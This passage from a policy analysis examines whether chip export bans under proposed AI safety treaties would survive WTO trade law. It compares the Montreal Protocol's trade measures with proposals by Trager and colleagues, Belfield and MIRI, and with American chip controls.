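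Other treaties have less demanding exemptions than paragraph 8. Parties to CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, may accept a non-party's export papers if these substantially match the treaty's requirements. Traders exploited this by routing wildlife through non-parties, so the parties began to require details of the authorities that issued the papers.

### Article XX and AI chips

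*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that states restrict trade in AI products and chips with countries whose AI regulation an international body has not certified. A legal appendix concludes that such restrictions are "prima facie" compatible with trade law. It cites the exceptions for security and for life and health, and argues that the restrictions would probably also pass the WTO's necessity test. That test weighs the importance of the interest, how much the measure helps protect it, how much the measure restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

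A ban on chip exports to some WTO members appears to conflict with Article XI of the GATT, and also with Article I if other members can still buy the chips. The government that imposed the ban would then have to prove that an exception applies. Article XX(g) would not apply because the ban does not conserve a natural resource, so a safety treaty would have to rely on Article XX(b).

Trager and colleagues are probably right that the risks they describe are important enough, but the link to human life would be harder to prove than it was for CFCs. Scientists could measure ozone loss and trace it to chlorine, whereas much of the case for restricting AI chips concerns disasters that have not happened. A ban could still be lawful. When the Appellate Body upheld a French ban on asbestos in 2001, it allowed governments to choose their own level of protection and to rely on a respected minority of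 scientists. But members of a chip treaty would need a credible account of how chips in an unregulated country could cause deaths in their own countries, and an international scientific assessment would help.

The appendix concedes that how much a ban would contribute to its goal, and what alternatives would be available, depend on the ban's design. A ban would contribute more if members controlled nearly all chip production, because outsiders could not easily buy elsewhere. A complainant would ask why members could not sell chips on condition that inspectors or built-in monitoring verified their use. If that worked nearly as well, it would be hard to call a complete ban necessary.

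Members that train dangerous systems themselves would also struggle to satisfy the opening clause, because they could hardly argue that they were protecting life from practices they allowed at home. They would need to accept the safety rules themselves and sell chips to outsiders that followed those rules. Certification based on a country's regulation could satisfy the clause, much as paragraph 8 does, if it was open to any government that met the standard, but certification based on alliances probably could not.

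Trager and colleagues also appeal to the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which permits technical rules for purposes that include safety and national security. That agreement mainly covers rules about products' characteristics and how they are made, so it probably doesn't cover a ban that depends only on the buyer's country. The shrimp rulings give better support to Trager and colleagues' proposed import ban on goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries. But customs officers enforcing it would face the same problem that led the Protocol's parties to abandon a ban on goods made with CFCs.

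### The security exception

Article XXI offers a different defence. It lets a member take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must relate to nuclear materials or to trade in arms or other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, or be taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations. Another paragraph protects action under United Nations Charter obligations to maintain peace and security, but it would cover a chip treaty's ban only if the Security Council or the Charter itself required the ban.

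For decades it was unclear whether anyone could review a government's use of the security exception. In 1949 Czechoslovakia challenged American export licences that treated it less favourably than other countries, and lost by 17 votes to 1. According to Jaffe, the other members refused to examine whether the licences broke Article I and went straight to the security exception.

In 2019, a WTO panel finally ruled on whether it could review a government's security measures, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking its road and rail shipments to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that the panel had no power to judge its security measures. The panel disagreed and decided for itself whether an emergency existed. It held that political or economic disputes do not count as emergencies unless they create military or public-order concerns. A government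 can define its own essential security interests and decide what is necessary to protect them, but it must act in good faith, and its measures must have a plausible connection to those interests. Russia won on this test because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency.

In their appendix, Trager and colleagues emphasise the words "which it considers necessary" but do not discuss this ruling, published four years earlier. Later panels have applied the ruling strictly. In December 2022 one panel rejected the United States' argument that national security justified its steel and aluminium tariffs. Another found that events in Hong Kong were not a grave enough emergency to justify American labelling rules for goods from Hong Kong.

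### China's complaint about chip controls

China complained to the WTO in December 2022 about American restrictions on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and expanded its complaint three times, most recently in January 2025. Under Article I, it argues that American rules treat buyers in China worse than buyers elsewhere. It points out that officials usually refuse licences for listed Chinese companies, while a later version of the rules presumes approval for some other destinations. Under Article XI, it argues that the licence requirements restrict exports. The United States agreed to talks but replied that national security is a political matter that the WTO cannot review.

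The complaint has not reached a panel. Jaffe considers both the alleged breaches and the security defence "a surprisingly close call", since no panel has decided whether security-based export controls violate Article I or XI. China's case under Article XI looks stronger than Jaffe suggests, because Article XI names export licences and panels in other disputes have treated licences that officials may refuse as restrictions. Jaffe's doubt rests partly on the argument that the drafters meant only licences used to administer quotas. He also cites a panel that accepted licensing where another GATT provision, such as Article XXI, justified the underlying restriction. Either way, the outcome would probably depend on the security exception.

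The United States could argue that AI chips indirectly supply China's armed forces, or that its tensions with China amount to an emergency. The first argument may be easier to prove, but the controls also cover chips for civilian use, and China says their real aim is to preserve an American technological lead. The *Russia* panel's test does not rule out the second argument, but the Hong Kong ruling makes it harder to prove.

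A Chinese victory at the WTO might change little, because the United States could appeal to an Appellate Body that has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, leaving the panel's ruling without binding effect. The United States has blocked the selection of new members 100 times, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. Meanwhile, Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026) reported in June that China's commerce ministry had again urged the United States to end its discriminatory measures.

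A chip ban under a safety treaty and one for national security would therefore need different evidence.

| | Safety treaty, Article XX(b) | National security, Article XXI(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Protecting life or health | Protecting essential security interests, defined in good faith |
| Circumstances | No emergency needed | Military supply, war or an international emergency (or nuclear materials) |
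| Link between ban and aim | The ban contributes to the aim, and no less restrictive alternative is reasonably available | The link is plausible; the government judges necessity |
| Treatment of other countries | Like treatment where the same conditions prevail | No such requirement |

A government that relies on Article XXI may single out a rival without offering it a way to qualify for trade. Under Article XX, a safety treaty would have to let even a rival buy chips if the rival met the same safety conditions as the members.

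## How AI treaty proposals and chip controls compare with Article 4

A safety treaty that allowed chip sales to any state that met its conditions would be a club-based treaty, one that starts with a few states and reserves some benefit for those that accept its rules. Three detailed proposals for AI take this form. Their models come from aviation, shipping, banking and arms control rather than Article 4, and they differ in what an outsider must do to regain access to chips.

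### Three proposals

Trager and colleagues propose certifying countries whose laws meet minimum safety standards and whose regulators can enforce them. In one version, developers would need a licence for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence.

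They also suggest certifying a country only if it enforces the scheme's bans on chip exports and on imports that depend on uncertified AI. Paragraph 8 of Article 4 has a similar rule, under which a non-party counts as compliant only if it also refuses trade with other non-parties. Governments normally need political will to punish a state that breaks an agreement, but under this rule they would need it to hold back, because they would be risking their own certification. Trager and colleagues accept that such an agreement would be harder to launch, and that if one large market left, others might follow. They model their proposal on the international bodies for aviation and shipping, and on the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

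Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits what nuclear material can be exported to states that do not comply with international safeguards. Members would stop exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that an international AI agency had not found compliant, and a state that later complied could buy again. Members would first record each chip and its owner in a registry, then audit suppliers, then require security features on the chips, and finally withhold chips from states outside the scheme.

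The third proposal aims to halt the development of more capable AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and restricts research on better algorithms. Members would use monitored facilities to house any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

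Under Article VI of the draft, chip sales between parties have a presumption of approval, and sales to non-parties have a presumption of denial. Non-parties would also need permission to buy many chips unrelated to AI, because the article covers all chips made with 28-nanometre or more advanced processes.

An outsider would normally regain access by joining, and Article VI gives no test for overcoming the presumption of denial. Scher and colleagues do suggest a special arrangement for Taiwan, which is not a party to the NPT but accepts nuclear inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. But China would hold a veto on the proposed treaty's Executive Council, so it could probably block the special arrangement, as its opposition ruled out an exemption for Taiwan under the Montreal Protocol.

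Scher and colleagues support the ban on sales to non-parties by citing the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention, Western export controls during the Cold War and current American chip controls. They cite the Montreal Protocol on a different point, as a treaty that led Congress to amend domestic law.

### Who cites the Montreal Protocol

Other writers on AI treaties cite the Protocol, but not for its trade bans. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, calls it an "interesting precedent" because it banned CFCs. He warns that much more money is at stake in AI, and contrasts a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's stock value of $4 trillion. A market's size and a company's stock value are not directly comparable, and his own rough guess is that the AI industry is about thirty times larger. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit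 Frontier AI*, examines how the Protocol and other treaties end, and finds that none sets criteria for ending the whole agreement.

Josephine Schwab, who leads a research team at the Arcadia Impact AI Safety Governance Taskforce, does appeal to the trade bans. She argues that the Paris climate agreement failed partly because countries could leave it without penalty, and that an AI treaty should penalize countries that opt out, as the Protocol's measures against non-signatories did. Her examples are conditions on market access and links to legal liability. Her argument therefore supports the import ban that Trager and colleagues propose at least as well as it supports a ban on chip exports.

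### American controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022 without a treaty. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted every country into a tier for chip licences. It also covered some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally withdrew most of it on 19 November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the replacement regulation.

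The new regulation covers rented chips. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best processors could still rent time on them in another country. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide significant computing power (the equivalent of about 760 H100s or more) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The Commerce Department's export control office says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around limits on physical shipments (BIS 2026).

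The regulation also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on to China. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that weak enforcement over 18 months may have let these subsidiaries buy advanced chips without one, though Trump administration officials dispute that there was a gap.

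Pax Silica, which the United States launched with several partners in December 2025, is closer to a club. Its founding declaration commits members to cooperate on supply chains for chips and minerals, but it is not a treaty and does not ban trade with non-members.

The table compares the three proposals and the American controls with Article 4.

| | Article 4 | Trager and colleagues | Belfield | Scher and colleagues | American controls |
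|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open membership | Any state | Any country that meets the standard | Any state that complies, though probably without China at first | Any state, under American and Chinese leadership | No members |
| Route back through compliance | Join, or prove compliance | Certification | Compliance with safeguards | Join | Licence decisions, with no safety standard to meet |
| Bans in both directions | Yes | Yes | Chip exports only | Chip exports only | Chip exports, including for remote use |
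| Outsiders that can make the good | China and India at first | Depends on who is uncertified | China, if it stays out | Almost none, if China joins | China |
| Main leaks | Smuggling, and production in parties with later deadlines | Goods made with uncertified AI | Smuggling, home production, better algorithms | Hidden clusters, research abroad | Smuggling, rented chips, home production |

The American controls differ most from Article 4 in how the restrictions can be lifted. A Chinese company faces the controls because its headquarters are in China, and neither the company nor its government can lift them by adopting safety rules. Belfield presents his proposed agreement as an improvement because it would give an excluded state a way to regain access.

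### Imports, services and goods made with AI

The Protocol's parties needed to keep out cheap CFCs. Members of a chip treaty would have less reason to worry about importing chips, since they would control most of the supply, but they might worry more about importing AI services. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes banning imports of AI services developed in non-party states, whose companies could otherwise undercut members' companies by spending less on safety.

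Trager and colleagues' proposed import ban on goods made with uncertified AI would face the same difficulty as paragraph 4 of Article 4, which covers goods made with CFCs. A car designed with the help of an uncertified AI model carries no trace of the model. Importers could ask suppliers to declare which AI systems they had used, but customs officers could check only the paperwork.

A ban on AI services is more practical, because the customer usually knows which company provides the service and where it is based. This makes it closer to the ban on CFCs themselves. The ban on services would still miss a company that downloaded a foreign model and ran it on its own computers. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products.

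The American regulation is stricter on exports than Article 4, whose product ban covered only imports. The American rule on remote access still covers chips that a foreign manufacturer has built into its own equipment, however small their share of the equipment's value.

### Who can make the chips

Advanced AI chips are much harder to make than the CFCs that China and India produced for themselves. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines required, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Belfield points out that each product on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have between one and three. Most countries would therefore find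 it much harder to get around being cut off from chips than from CFCs.

Belfield adds that outsiders cannot easily prepare by stockpiling chips, because new generations make old ones uncompetitive within years or even months. The MIRI Technical Governance Team makes the same argument and notes that chips also wear out. But obsolescence would help MIRI's draft treaty less than Belfield's. MIRI's draft would stop members from training more powerful models and allow limits on chip production, so members would have less need for newer chips and an outsider's old chips would stay competitive for longer.

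Denying chips to a country also gives it a reason to build its own industry. Belfield replies that existing export controls already create this incentive. In 2024 he judged that self-sufficiency was years, if not decades, away. A year later Scher and colleagues noted that China's emerging supply chain was already producing some notable AI chips. The incentive may also be stronger than it was for CFCs, because a new chip factory outside Belfield's agreement would face a growing market, whereas the market for CFCs was shrinking as most of the world gave them up.

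*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) raises the related concern that a club restricting chip exports could harm the American semiconductor industry and weaken the country's technological lead.

### What can leak

Ozone loss depends on the total quantity of CFCs that escape into the air, so the Protocol could prevent most of the loss even if some production continued outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would fail if a single project anywhere built superintelligence, so they can accept far less activity outside its controls than the Protocol's parties could.

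Smuggling already takes place on a large scale, so Belfield's 2024 assessment that diversion was "relatively small and insignificant" is out of date. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, measured by the power they use, that have reached China (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). That is nearly a third of the 5 gigawatts that Belfield expected the largest training runs to need by 2030.

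The proposals and the American controls treat rented chips differently. Scher and colleagues would let non-parties rent chips in member countries, because inspectors could monitor how they were used. This is safer than selling the chips, but it gives outsiders less reason to join, since they could rent much of the computing power they want. They note that members could ban rentals too. American experience suggests a ban would be expensive. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November regulation. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese developers may move training to China and keep running finished models abroad.

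Researchers keep finding algorithms that get more out of each chip, a kind of leakage that the Protocol never faced. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster their treaty would leave unmonitored, would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. If better algorithms could produce an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, the same cluster could train it in about ten weeks.

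That is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as chips, and would forbid members' citizens and companies from funding, teaching or otherwise assisting banned research anywhere. Article 4 only requires parties to "discourage" exports of CFC technology. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks that a country with few chips would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage. Belfield's proposals don't include a research ban, and he concedes that significant algorithmic improvements would make them much less compelling.

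Published models are even harder to contain, because anyone can copy the files. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the MIRI draft's limit, and many were available to download. Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty could take those back, so they would limit further large-scale training of them. A chip ban would still make the models expensive to run at scale. American controls no longer cover model weights, because the November regulation removed that part of the Diffusion Rule.

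Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Four years of export controls have therefore not kept China far behind, although the gap might have been smaller without them. An outsider that obtained enough chips could also move quickly, since the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took around four months.

### Why a rival might stay out

Barrett assumes in his model of trade bans that outsiders have trade to lose. Chinese companies already cannot freely buy the best American chips, so a threat to withhold them would add little pressure on China to join. Restored access, which Belfield's agreement would offer, could still be a reward. But China would have to accept foreign monitoring of its AI industry to get it, and might prefer to rely on its own chips. Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely, because of general hostility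 between the United States and China, Chinese objections to the export controls and Western fears of espionage.

Scher and colleagues' proposal avoids this problem by making China a founding member with a veto. With China as a member, almost no country outside the treaty could make advanced chips, and the ban would be much stronger than Article 4 was in 1990. But the treaty would depend on China's agreement from the start, whereas the Protocol took effect without China or India.

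Smaller countries might object that a chip treaty divides the world into states that are allowed to have powerful AI and states that are not. Belfield acknowledges that critics make the same complaint about the NPT, and he thinks large chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent limits on their access. He replies that any state can qualify by complying with the safeguards. That answers only part of the complaint, because he also proposes that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs in a joint project.

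The MIRI draft applies the same training limits to every member, including the United States and China. But those two countries would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, and inspectors from both would have to approve any training run above 10²² FLOP in any member state. Trager and colleagues propose giving states without advanced AI industries seats on the governing board, and offering to monitor companies for countries that lack the capacity to do it themselves.

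Under the MIRI Technical Governance Team's proposal, members would also get access to shared computing power, and richer members would help poorer ones with technical assistance and costs. This is the closest any of the proposals comes to the Multilateral Fund. The proposal does not specify how much the richer members would pay, a question the Protocol's parties also left open in 1987.
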